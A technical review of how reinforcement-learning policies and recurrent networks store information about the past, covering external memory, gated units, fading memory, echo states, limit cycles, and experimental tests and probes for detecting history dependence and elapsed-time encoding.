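An agent that can write to an external memory can keep time without moving. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, gave a memoryless policy a set of bits that it could change and that formed part of its next observation. Three bits would be enough to count eight steps if the policy responded to 000 by writing 001, to 001 by writing 010, and so on. In one version of their design, the agent can write and act in the same step. In the other, changing the memory takes at least one step, so an agent that updated a counter at every step could do nothing else.

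*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of observations that record the past. It defines an observation o as an artifact of a different observation o′ if, whenever the agent observes o, it must have observed o′ earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the folded page, she can be certain that she saw it unfolded before.

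They prove that an artifact makes part of the history redundant. If a history H contains an artifact, there is a history H′ with one observation fewer that predicts the next observation equally well:

I(Oₜ₊₁;H) = I(Oₜ₊₁;H′)

The proof removes the observation at that step, o′, from the history, leaving H′. By the chain rule, this reduces the predictive information by I(Oₜ₊₁;o′|H′), which is zero because H′ still contains o, and o determines o′.

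The definition requires only that o′ occurred at some time before o, while the proof assumes that it occurred a fixed number of steps before o. An observation can therefore meet the definition by showing that o′ happened, without showing when. Suppose an agent sees a door handle turn at one of eight equally likely steps, and sees an open door from step 9 onwards. The open door guarantees that the handle turned, so it fits the definition, but it leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty about when. If the handle always turned exactly four steps before the door first appeared open, the first sight of the open door would also show when the handle turned.

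A record that keeps changing at a known rate can also show when something happened. If the door starts at 90 degrees and closes by 1 degree per step, an angle of 60 degrees means it opened 30 steps ago. Holding the door at 60 degrees would stop this clock, just as holding the dot still did.

The experiments test whether visible records reduce the capacity an agent needs, which Martin and colleagues measure by its number of trainable weights. The agent has to find a goal on a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent sees at most the 3 × 3 cells around it. The researchers say that an agent has externalized memory if it does at least as well with a record in view as a larger agent of the same design does without one. For simple agents that compute a weighted sum of pixels, the average total rewards over 30 runs were as follows:

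| What the grid shows | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action collected over three times as much as one that had 64 weights per action and no visible path. The effect was smaller in multilayer networks. A network with two layers of 16 units scored 4,191 with the path, while a network with three layers of 16 units scored 3,658 without it.

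Much of this may not concern memory. The researchers drew the shortest path themselves, so it works more like a guide than a record of anything the agent did. Landmarks also helped, perhaps because they made the cells easier to tell apart. For the simple agents, the number of weights also sets the size of the view. An agent with 16 weights sees only 4 × 4 pixels, so it may be limited as much by its small view as by a lack of memory.

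The fading path comes closest to a real record because the agent draws it by moving, but the evidence here is weaker. The agent with 256 weights and a path did significantly better than the agent with 400 weights and no path. But without a path, the 400-weight agent did worse than the 256-weight agent, so it was easy to beat, and the 576-weight agent without a path scored higher than either.

Because the path fades, its condition could in principle show how long ago the agent passed. Each move adds 8 pixels to the path. At every step, the program picks 300 of the image's 10,816 pixels at random and erases path pixels among them with a probability of 25%. Any given path pixel therefore has about a 0.7% chance of disappearing per step, and half are gone after about 100 steps. The number of pixels left is a poor measure of age, because a stretch with 4 of its 8 pixels is most likely about 100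 steps old but could easily be 50 or 200, and a second visit adds new pixels. Martin and colleagues measured only reward, so it is unknown whether their agents respond to the age of the path. One could find out by comparing a trained agent's choices in the same cell with a fresh path and with a faded one.

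## How does a recurrent network carry the past forward?

A recurrent network keeps a record of the past in its hidden state, whereas a feedforward policy has to rely on its surroundings for one. The rule that updates the hidden state determines what the record contains and how long it lasts.

### A leaky unit

A leaky unit keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value and adds the current input. If the fraction is 80%, the rule is

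hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Suppose the unit starts at 0 and receives an input of 1 at every step. Its activations are 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and so on, approaching 5, where the unit loses as much at each step as it gains. Identical inputs therefore produce different activations, and an observer could work out the elapsed time from them. But successive activations soon become hard to tell apart. Those at steps 1 and 2 differ by 0.8, while those at steps 20 and 21 differ by about 0.01.

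The unit also encodes order. An input of 1 followed by 0 leaves it at 0.8, while 0 followed by 1 leaves it at 1. Writing out the rule shows why:

hₜ = xₜ + 0.8xₜ₋₁ + 0.64xₜ₋₂ + 0.512xₜ₋₃ + …

Older inputs have less effect. A single pulse of 1 contributes 0.055 after 13 steps and 0.044 after 14, so if noise hides any effect smaller than 0.05, the pulse becomes undetectable at 14 steps, which is the unit's memory horizon. Reducing the noise tenfold would extend the horizon only to 24 steps.

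A single unit's value doesn't identify the whole input history, though. A value of 0.8 could come from a pulse of 1 at the previous step or a pulse of 0.8 at the current one. Adding a second unit that keeps 50% of its value at each step helps distinguish these cases. If there has been only one pulse and the two units are now at 1.024 and 0.25, the pulse was 2 and arrived three steps ago, because 2 × 0.8³ = 1.024 and 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25.

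Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, gave their agents a memory that starts with a set of leaky units with different decay rates. A second layer combines the decaying traces into units that each respond most strongly at a particular delay after an input. The responses broaden in proportion to the delay, so the memory is more precise for recent events than for old ones. The researchers calculated the memory's weights in advance instead of training them.

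Stacking layers can extend a network's record of past input even if every layer has the same decay rates. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) trained a four-layer network of this kind to classify sequences of 81 symbols, in which "letters" formed "words" and words formed "sentences". They then shuffled the input in blocks of various sizes and recorded the block size at which each layer's response lost half its correlation with its response to the unshuffled input. This size was about one symbol for the first layer and over a hundred for the fourth.

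### Gates

In an ordinary recurrent network, each unit's new value can depend on all the old ones:

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b)

Training sets W, U and b, and the function tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. An old input matters only while the weights in W keep passing on its effects. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, notes that a unit of this kind retains its own earlier value only partly and indirectly, which makes slow changes difficult to learn. He therefore also built networks of leaky units, including one in which each unit directly kept about 60% of its old value.

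The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, replaces the fixed fraction with one that the network computes afresh at each step. Each unit has a cell value cₜ as well as an output hₜ:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The network computes the proposed new content gₜ and the three gates fₜ, iₜ and oₜ from the current input and the previous outputs. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell value to keep, the input gate iₜ sets how much of gₜ to add, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell's value to pass to the rest of the network.

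A forget gate that stays at 0.8 makes the cell a leaky unit. With the gate at 0.99, a pulse takes 299 steps to fall below 5% of its size. A forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 keep the cell's value almost unchanged, while a forget gate near 0 erases it in one step. If both gates and the new content all stay close to 1, the cell's value rises by about 1 per step, so the cell works as a counter. Since the gates depend on earlier outputs as well as the current input, the same input may erase the cell's value after one sequence of inputs and preserve it after another.

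The output gate can hide the effect of earlier inputs from an experimenter. When oₜ is close to 0, so is hₜ, whatever value the cell holds. Two histories may then produce nearly identical outputs but very different cell values, and the difference may reappear in the outputs once the gate opens. An LSTM's hidden state consists of both the output vector and the cell vector, so a test for history dependence should compare both.

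The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, manages with two gates and no separate cell:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ

h̃ₜ = tanh(W(rₜhₜ₋₁) + Uxₜ + b)

The update gate zₜ sets how much of the old value the new content h̃ₜ replaces. When zₜ is 0.2, the unit keeps 80% of its old value. The reset gate rₜ sets how much the old state influences the new content. When rₜ is 0, the new content depends only on the current input, but the unit can still keep some of its old value through the first equation. Because a GRU always averages old and new values, a unit that starts at 0 stays between −1 and 1. It can rise slowly, but it can't count upwards without limit as an LSTM cell can.

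State-space models also carry a state from step to step, but they update it with a linear rule. Earlier models of this type applied the same rule at every step. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a selection mechanism that makes the update depend on the input. In the later Mamba-2 version, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it, the model multiplies the old state by a factor aₜ between 0 and 1 before adding new content:

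Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + new content

Factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 at three successive steps would leave 8.1% of the original state. The factor depends on the input and not on the stored state, so if two copies of such a layer start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks at every step, though it may shrink very slowly if the factors stay close to 1.

### Fading memory and echo states

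The leaky unit gradually loses information about past inputs, while an LSTM cell can hold a value for as long as its gates allow. The definition of fading memory in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) separates these cases. A system has fading memory if two input signals that were close in the recent past produce close outputs now, even if the signals differed in the distant past.

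The formal version uses a weight w(k) for inputs k steps old, which starts at 1 or less and declines towards 0. For any history u and any tolerance ε > 0, there must be some δ > 0 such that every history v that satisfies

|uₜ₋ₖ − vₜ₋ₖ| w(k) < δ for all k ≥ 0

produces a current output within ε of the output for u. Because the weight declines, the two histories can differ more and more as one goes further back.

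The leaky unit satisfies this definition with w(k) = 0.9ᵏ. Inputs from k steps ago can then differ by up to δ/0.9ᵏ, and the unit multiplies that difference by 0.8ᵏ. The scaled differences sum to at most 9δ over all k, so δ = ε/9 is small enough.

Boyd and Chua's counterexample is a device that outputs the largest input it has ever received. A spike from a million steps ago can affect its output as much as a spike now. The same is true of a unit that stores the colour of the first light indefinitely.

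Boyd and Chua also prove that if a system has fading memory, its inputs are bounded, and its rule doesn't change over time, then a polynomial in a finite number of recent inputs can match its output as closely as one likes, at all times. A feedforward network with enough stacked frames could therefore approximate a recurrent network with fading memory. For a leaky unit whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the last 21 inputs are enough to keep the error below 0.05. This is more than the 14 steps for a single pulse because the effects of old inputs can add up.

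The echo state property concerns the starting state. In Jaeger's definition, a network has echo states if its input history, extended indefinitely into the past, uniquely determines its current state:

hₜ = E(…, xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

For the leaky unit, E is the weighted sum given earlier. If one copy starts at 0 and another at 5, and both receive the same inputs, the gap between them falls below 0.05 after 21 steps. Only the inputs have a lasting effect. The state still depends on history, because different inputs lead to different states. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) expresses the same idea by requiring that exactly one sequence of states fit each sequence of inputs.

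Jaeger gives a one-unit example that lacks the property:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

With an input of 0 at every step, the unit settles at about 0.957 if it starts above zero and at about −0.957 if it starts below. It can stay there indefinitely, storing one bit about its past. But if every input lies between 3 and 4, the activations converge from all starting values and the bit is lost. Whether a network forgets its starting state can therefore depend on its inputs as well as its weights. *Echo State Property Linked to an Input* criticizes earlier definitions for not relating the network's response to the properties of its input.

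*Echoes of the Past* (2025) defines state forgetting as the convergence of any two starting states under the same inputs. Input forgetting requires convergence only for reachable states, those that some input history could have produced.

### Responses to a constant input

When the input never changes, any change in the activations has to come from the network's own dynamics. Four simple rules show the main possibilities:

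| Response | Rule | Activations | What they reveal about elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + 1, from 0 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, … | Less and less as the value nears 5 |
| Ramping | hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + 1, from 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | The exact step |
| Oscillation | hₜ = 1 − hₜ₋₁, from 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Whether the step is odd or even |
| Chaos | hₜ = 4hₜ₋₁(1 − hₜ₋₁), from 0.3 | 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, … | The step, if one knows the starting value precisely |

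Chaos amplifies small differences. If a second copy of the chaotic unit starts at 0.301, the gap between the copies grows from 0.001 to about 0.11 in seven steps. An early event can therefore have a large effect on later activations, but noise makes it very hard to infer the event from those activations.

Jaeger trained networks to produce several of these responses. One network, with 100 internal units and 20 input lines, had to indicate which line had last carried a pulse. Between pulses, it settled into one of 20 stable states. Once it had settled, its activations identified the line but not how long ago the pulse had arrived. Another network received a constant input of 0.2 and generated a chaotic signal it had learned from examples.

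### Cycles in trained policies

A policy's observations usually change, partly because of its own actions. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the hidden state behaves as these observations change. They trained ordinary recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models on 10 × 10 mazes, in which the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and on games from Procgen, a suite that includes CoinRun, Heist and Jumper and generates its levels automatically. Some models learned by gradient-based reinforcement learning, and others by evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that improve performance.

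Each agent played the same level several times in a row. It returned to the start after each episode but normally kept its hidden state, so any repetition in that state couldn't simply be the result of a reset. The agents explored at first, then settled into repeating the same behaviour. From that point, the hidden state followed a closed loop, passing through nearly the same values in every episode. By the end of a loop, it was typically within about 0.00001 of where it had started. The opening frame therefore produced almost the same activations in one late episode as in the next.

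To test whether these loops were stable, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny perturbation and tracked the distance δₜ between them. Their measure, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, is essentially the average of

log(δₜ₊₁/δₜ)

over many steps, 1,000 in their main comparison. For two leaky units that receive the same inputs, every ratio is 0.8, so the indicator is −0.22. A negative value means that the distance shrinks on average, and a positive value means that it grows. The values for trained policies clustered below zero in all three comparisons, which covered GRUs in mazes and both GRUs and Mamba models in Jumper. Networks with random weights had positive values.

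The contrast suggests that training made the policies more stable, but the comparison might have come out differently with random weights of another scale. Jaeger's untrained networks forget their starting states when their random recurrent weights are small enough. The state update in random Mamba models shrinks differences when the inputs are the same, so their divergence presumably comes through the environment, where a small change in the hidden state can alter an action and then every later observation. If so, the indicator measures the stability of the agent and its environment together, not just the network's memory.

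Recovery from perturbations was much slower in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish. Li and colleagues attribute this to moving enemies, projectiles and prey, which make the observations less repetitive. All their tasks were episodic, and they leave open whether policies in continuing tasks would settle into cycles, come to rest or behave chaotically.

### What contraction erases

Li and colleagues explain the cycles with a theorem about contraction. An update is contracting if, for any given input, it multiplies the distance between two states by at most some λ < 1. When the inputs repeat every T steps, each full cycle multiplies the distance by at most λᵀ. All starting states in the contracting region therefore approach a single sequence of states that repeats every T steps.

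The leaky unit shows what this does to information about time. Give it the inputs 1, 0, 0 over and over:

| Cycle | After the 1 | After the first 0 | After the second 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 1.512 | 1.210 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 1.774 | 1.419 | 1.135 |
| 10 | 2.047 | 1.637 | 1.310 |
| 11 | 2.048 | 1.638 | 1.311 |

The two zeros are the same input, but in later cycles they leave the unit in states about 0.33 apart, so an observer could always tell from the state which zero had just arrived. States at the same position in cycles 10 and 11 differ by only about 0.001, so even slight noise would hide how many cycles had passed. Each new pulse renews the information about position, but nothing in the input renews the cycle count. A separate counter could preserve the count, but its update would not be contracting.

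A network can also generate its own repeating input. Jaeger trained a network with 400 internal units to play "The House of the Rising Sun" repeatedly, with each output fed back as input to the next step. The melody lasts 48 steps, and the same note fills eight consecutive steps across the end of one repetition and the start of the next. To leave that note on time, the network has to be in different states at the first and eighth of these steps. During training, Jaeger fed the network the correct notes instead of its own outputs, and after 500 steps its states repeated every 48 steps to the limit of the computer's precision. These states could identify the position in the melody (about 5.6 bits of information), but not how many times the melody had played.

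In Jaeger's first attempt, the cycle was unstable. The network played correctly for a while and then drifted into an unrelated pattern. Adding a little noise during training made the cycle stable, so the network returned to it after small deviations.

A policy can retain information about its level despite contraction, as long as its behaviour keeps renewing that information. Agents that repeat different routes through a maze receive different series of observations, and each series can maintain its own cycle. Li and colleagues tested whether the hidden state carries useful knowledge of the route. They took a state from an agent that had settled on the best path and inserted it at the start of a new run, keeping only the components most correlated with the route's shape and randomizing the rest. The agent then typically settled on its path in about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they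 randomized only the route-related components, the advantage disappeared.

The theorem guarantees a single cycle only within a contracting region. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states and fed every copy the same repeating sequence of recorded observations for 1,000 steps. The copies ended up in many different cycles, most of which produced the wrong actions, so the network does not contract everywhere. Like the tanh unit with two resting values, it could preserve a difference between starting states even when the inputs were identical.

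This is evidence against state forgetting under those inputs, but it doesn't settle whether the policy has input forgetting in the sense of *Echoes of the Past*. Some of the random states may be impossible for any real history to produce. Starting the copies from hidden states recorded after different episodes would test whether real histories can leave such lasting differences.

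## How can history dependence be detected?

A matched-input test checks for history dependence directly by presenting the same current input after different histories and comparing the activations. The dependence is rarely obvious from a trained network's weights. Researchers also use probes to decode elapsed time, but a probe can succeed even on a network with no memory, so its success doesn't establish history dependence.

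### The matched-input test

A reader could run the test on a policy as follows:

1. Freeze the weights and any running averages, switch off dropout, and keep the hardware, software and batch size the same throughout.
2. Choose a layer and a current input. The input has to include everything that enters the network at that step, such as the previous action or a clock.
3. Collect many histories that differ in content, order and length, preferably from recorded episodes.
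4. For each history, start from the usual initial hidden state, feed in the recorded inputs one at a time, then present the chosen input and record the activations.
5. Repeat every history several times.
6. Compare the spread of activations across histories with the spread across repeats of one history.

Step 4 uses recorded inputs instead of the environment because two runs might never reach the same input if the network's own actions determined its next input. The histories need different lengths because a unit that only counts steps has the same value after any two histories of equal length.

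For one unit, with n runs of each history, the comparison in step 6 can use the ratio

R = n × (variance of the history averages) / (average variance within a history)

R should be close to 1 if history makes no difference, because averaging n noisy runs divides their variance by n, and it rises above 1 if history matters. In a layer with thousands of units, some will have a large R by chance. Shuffling the history labels among the runs and recomputing R shows how large these chance values get. When repeated runs agree to the last bit, R can't be computed because its denominator is zero, but it isn't needed because any difference between histories is real.

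*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) reports a test of this kind on an LSTM trained to predict the next word. The researchers took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each at ", and". The network read the second part after its real first part, and also after 30 passages from elsewhere in the novel. The second part was the same each time, so any difference in the cell values while the network read it had to come from the earlier words. The cell vectors for the two conditions were almost uncorrelated at first and became more alike as the network read more of the shared words. This happened more slowly in the second layer than in the first.

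Testing many histories makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures how the order of earlier text affects a language model's predictions by comparing the real context with a shuffled one. Its main analysis shuffled each context once, and a later check used 20 shuffles. The average result across collections of text barely changed, but some individual results became much less noisy. For German TED talks, the fitted curve explained 97% of the variance, up from 66%.

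Step 5 has required more care in neuroscience because brains don't respond identically each time the same input is repeated. In *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window*, Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025) played short segments of sound to ferrets in two different orders, so that each segment had different neighbours. They correlated each neuron's responses across the two orders and compared this with a noise ceiling, the correlation between two repeats of the same order. For nearly every neuron that responded reliably to sound, the correlation across orders reached the ceiling if the segments were long enough, which meant that the earlier sounds no longer affected the response by that point.

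Sabat and colleagues point out that this method treats anything that changes between repeats as noise, including memory that builds up from one repeat to the next. The same mistake can easily happen with a recurrent network if the experimenter doesn't reset the hidden state before each run. Traces of the previous run then increase the spread of responses within a history and can hide real history dependence. Correlations can also miss history dependence. If one history raises a unit's activation by 0.3 for every test input, the two sets of responses still correlate perfectly, so it helps to check the differences too.

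### Measuring the memory horizon

To find out how long an effect lasts, the experimenter varies how far back the histories differ, changing either only the input k steps back or every input more than k steps back. Changing all the older inputs can give a longer horizon. For the leaky unit that keeps 80% of its value at each step, the horizon is 21 steps instead of 14.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows...*, used the first way on language models. They swapped one word in a 600-word text and measured how much each unit's activation changed Δ words later:

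θ(Δ) = average of |a(k + Δ) − a*(k + Δ)|

Here k is the position of the swapped word, a is the activation for the original text and a* is the activation for the altered one. The average runs over many texts and swaps. The researchers then divided by θ(0), the change at the swapped word itself. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the best simple description of the result was a mixture of two curves:

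c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵖ + (1 − c)exp(−qΔ)

The first term is a power law and the second is an exponential, and the horizon depends heavily on which one dominates. In GPT-2's sixth layer, the median q was about 0.7, so the exponential term falls tenfold every 3.3 words. In the last layer, the median p was about 0.5, so the power-law term falls tenfold only when the distance grows a hundredfold. A measurement ten times as precise would extend the horizon by about three words in the first case and multiply it by about a hundred in the second. A reported memory horizon therefore means little without the smallest effect that the test could detect.

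In the same test, swapping a word affected an untrained model about equally at every distance, so the trained models had learned the decline.

The horizon also depends on what comes between the old input and the current one. Skrill and Norman-Haignere gave GPT-2 strings of five 12-word sentences with punctuation and capitals removed. In the later layers, the effect of a swapped word still dropped at the sentence boundaries. Chien and colleagues found that most units in their LSTM showed little effect of the earlier passage when it ended with a full stop. Liu and Ding, in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, found a similar drop using only a model's outputs, by comparing its predictions from a few nearby words with those from the full text. For a game-playing policy, the start of a new level might have the same effect as a full stop,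 so a horizon measured within a level may not hold across the boundary.

Units in the same layer can retain context for very different lengths of time. Chien and colleagues measured each unit's timescale, the number of words its activation difference took to fall by half. Of the 635 units they could measure, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and about 13% had timescales over 7. A few still showed a large difference after 20 words, which an average over the layer would obscure. The ranking of units by timescale was fairly stable across texts, with a correlation of 0.82 between timescales measured on *Anna Karenina* and on Wikipedia.

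The content of earlier inputs can matter for longer than their order. Chien and colleagues cite an earlier study of LSTM language models by Khandelwal and others, in which words up to 200 tokens back affected prediction but their order mattered only within the last 50 tokens. An experimenter can separate the effects of content and order by shuffling the old inputs instead of replacing them.

Swapping inputs one at a time is slow when the history is long. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, use gradients instead. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every earlier observation. They divide each observation's gradient by the total for the episode and call the result recall density. In the fully observable versions of their games, the latest frame contains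 everything the agent needs, so recall density should be concentrated at the end of the episode, but they found it spread over the whole episode.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, though. When Jaeger's unit with two resting values, hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), rests at 0.957 with an input of 0, each step multiplies the effect of a tiny change by about 0.17, so less than a ten-millionth of it is left after ten steps. But a single input of −4 would have flipped the unit to its negative resting value, and it would have stayed there. The gradient therefore suggests that an input affects the unit for only a few steps, even though the unit can store one bit indefinitely.

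Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimated the mutual information between an agent's past behaviour and its current action, which gives a lower bound on the memory that any agent with the same policy must have. They applied this to agents that received stacked frames in 49 Atari games and found that memory use differed sharply between games. The method needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour, not access to its network, but it can't detect history that changes the activations without changing the action.

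### Histories that could not occur

Splicing a recorded history onto a chosen frame can produce a sequence that the environment never would. For example, the agent may be in one corner of a maze at one step and beside the exit at the next. If the activations differ from those after a normal approach, the network may be responding to the jump rather than to anything it usually remembers. Wang and colleagues report that situations unlike those in training can contaminate a policy's memory and disturb its behaviour long afterwards, so letting a few shared steps pass after the splice may not remove the effect of the jump.

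The measured effect of context can depend on what the experimenter replaces it with. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026) tested speech recognition models that transcribe 20 seconds of audio, with more audio on either side as context. It replaced the surrounding audio with segments from the same recording, from other recordings in the same collection, or from a different collection. Segments from the same recording did the least harm, and segments from a different collection did slightly more harm than segments from other recordings in the same collection.

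An unnatural history can also hide history dependence. Researchers often use blank frames as a neutral history, but if blank frames appeared only between episodes during training, the policy may have learned to clear its memory when one appears. Two histories that both end in blank frames would then lead to the same activations, even though the policy retains a lot of information from earlier frames in normal play.

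One remedy is to search the recorded episodes for inputs that recur after different histories. The T-Maze provides these automatically, since every corridor cell looks the same after either cue. When exact matches are rare, small, plausible changes are better than complete replacement. Skrill and Norman-Haignere chose each substitute word from the five most probable at that point according to another model.

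Sabat and colleagues tested whether using only random surroundings changed their estimated windows. They had cut their short segments out of longer ones, so some segments also appeared in their natural surroundings. They estimated the windows once by comparing responses in natural and random surroundings, and again by comparing responses in two sets of random surroundings. The estimates didn't differ significantly. If they had, the one that used natural surroundings would have been more trustworthy.

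A positive result from unnatural histories still shows that the network can respond differently to the same input. Whether it does so in practice depends on the histories that actually occur, which are the ones I(A;H|O) averages over.

### Decoding elapsed time

A simple time probe predicts the step from a weighted sum of the activations:

t̂ = w·a + b

Training adjusts w and b to bring the predictions t̂ as close as possible to the true steps. In episodes of 100 steps, always guessing the middle step gives an average error of 25 steps. An error of 2 steps on new data would show that the activations carry time information, in the sense of I(A;T), but not that the network remembers anything, because such a result can have several ordinary causes other than memory.

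The most likely explanation is that the input contains timing information, which can happen even when nobody has deliberately added a time signal. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a system that decodes words from brain recordings, using a three-second window that starts at each word. Neighbouring windows share about 91% of their samples on average, so anyone with two of them can work out the time between the words by aligning the samples they share. Stacked game frames overlap in the same way.

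The control is a second probe that receives only the raw input. It needs to be powerful enough to find what is there, because a weighted sum of pixels may fail to read a displayed clock that a later layer has already deciphered. A fairer comparison trains one probe on the input and another on the input and the activations together. The quantity of interest is

I(A;T|O) = H(T|O) − H(T|O,A)

where H(T|O) is the uncertainty about the step that remains for someone who knows the input. Each probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, estimates one of the two terms. Both estimates are too high if the probes are imperfect, so their difference may err in either direction. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated mutual information without a probe of this kind, by training a separate network to push up a lower bound on it. There, too, a low figure may mean only that the estimator did badly.

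A flexible probe may also memorize which inputs go with which steps. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this in language models. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every distinct word had a random tag that it always kept. Only a probe that memorized words could do well on the control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

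| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes low selectivity to mean that nobody can tell whether the probe used spurious features.

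The equivalent control task for elapsed time gives each distinct observation a random step number and keeps that number whenever the observation recurs. If a probe predicts these numbers well, it can recognize individual observations, and that may be all it needs to predict the true steps. The control works only if observations recur. If camera images never repeat exactly, the probe can't predict the random number assigned to a new one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unrealistic, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The objection also applies here, because a real observation may occur at many different steps. Control accuracy is best interpreted as a measure of how much the probe can memorize.

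Randomly dividing steps between training and test sets can leak information between them. Activations at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so most test steps will have a near-copy in the training set. With 60% of steps in training, the chance that at least one of a step's two neighbours is there is 84% (1 − 0.4²). A probe that looks up the most similar training example can then predict the time to within a step, even if the activations change differently in every episode and contain no shared clock. Splitting the data by whole episodes prevents this, provided that the episodes aren't near-copies of each other.

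In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) split their data at random in this way, with 60% of the activity vectors used for training. The leak probably did little harm, because their probe was a linear regression on 128 units, which has far too few parameters to memorize thousands of episodes. With a larger probe and fewer episodes, the same split could produce a spurious result.

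Slowly changing signals also tend to correlate by accident. Suppose two unrelated leaky units each keep 99% of their value per step and receive independent random inputs. For signals with a step-to-step correlation of φ, a standard approximation for the number of independent data points in n steps is

n(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²)

For φ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the effective sample size is about 10. A correlation of 0.3 between the two units would not be unusual at that size, though with 1,000 independent points it would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. Elapsed time also changes slowly, so a probe that combines a hundred drifting units will fit it closely in a single episode, whatever those units encode. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), who present *DRLViz*, a tool for inspecting the memory of game-playing agents, list correlations over time and space among the reasons such a memory is hard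 to interpret.

One control pairs the activations from each episode with the labels from another. This works for the number of steps since a cue, if the cue comes at different times. It doesn't work for the step number, which runs 1, 2, 3 in every episode, so swapping the labels changes nothing. A circular shift avoids this problem. It moves each episode's activations along by a random number of steps and wraps the end around to the beginning. The signals stay as smooth as before, except at the join, but no longer line up with the start of the episode. Lin and colleagues used such shifts to decide whether a single unit was tuned to time, requiring the unit to beat 99% of 100 shifted versions. A unit that only follows a brightening screen would also pass this test, so the raw-input control is still necessary.

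Even a clean result may not be due to training, because a recurrent network's activations can indicate the time just by settling from their starting values. Lin and colleagues found that almost all the units in their untrained networks met their criterion for tuning to time. The control is to run the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. If the probe does as well there as on the trained network, the time information is real but can't be attributed to training. The scale of the random weights affects how long the network takes to settle, so several scales are worth trying.

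Holding the input constant, as with the frozen dot, removes every external clue, so if a probe trained on ordinary episodes still counts correctly, the count must come from inside the network. Failure is harder to interpret, because the frozen input may put the network into states that were absent from the probe's training data. Training a second probe on constant-input episodes can show whether the information is missing or only encoded differently.

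### Training a probe at one time and testing it at another

A probe for a quantity such as the colour of a cue can show whether the network represents it in the same way throughout an episode. The experimenter trains the probe on activations from one step, say step 10, tests it at another, say step 50, and repeats this for every pair of steps. If probes trained at one step work at all the others, the format is stable. If each probe works at the step it was trained on but fails at later ones, the network still encodes the colour but represents it differently over time.

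A probe can fail at a later time step simply because activations have drifted. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for red and 0 for green at step 10, and the probe's threshold is 0.5. If the unit drifts upwards, its activation may be 3 for red and 2 for green by step 50. The probe then classifies every input as red and is right half the time, although the activations for the two colours still differ by 1. Subtracting the average activation at each step before testing removes this kind of drift.

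Successful transfer between contexts can also be misleading. *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects...* (2024) trained decoders on speech sounds in one context and tested them in others. Earlier work on brain recordings had found partial transfer and concluded that the brain represents each sound partly independently of its context. The paper argues that partial transfer could arise simply because the same sound is acoustically similar in different contexts. Full transfer to every context would be much stronger evidence. For a policy, one can run the same cross-time test on the raw inputs to measure how much transfer they produce on their own.

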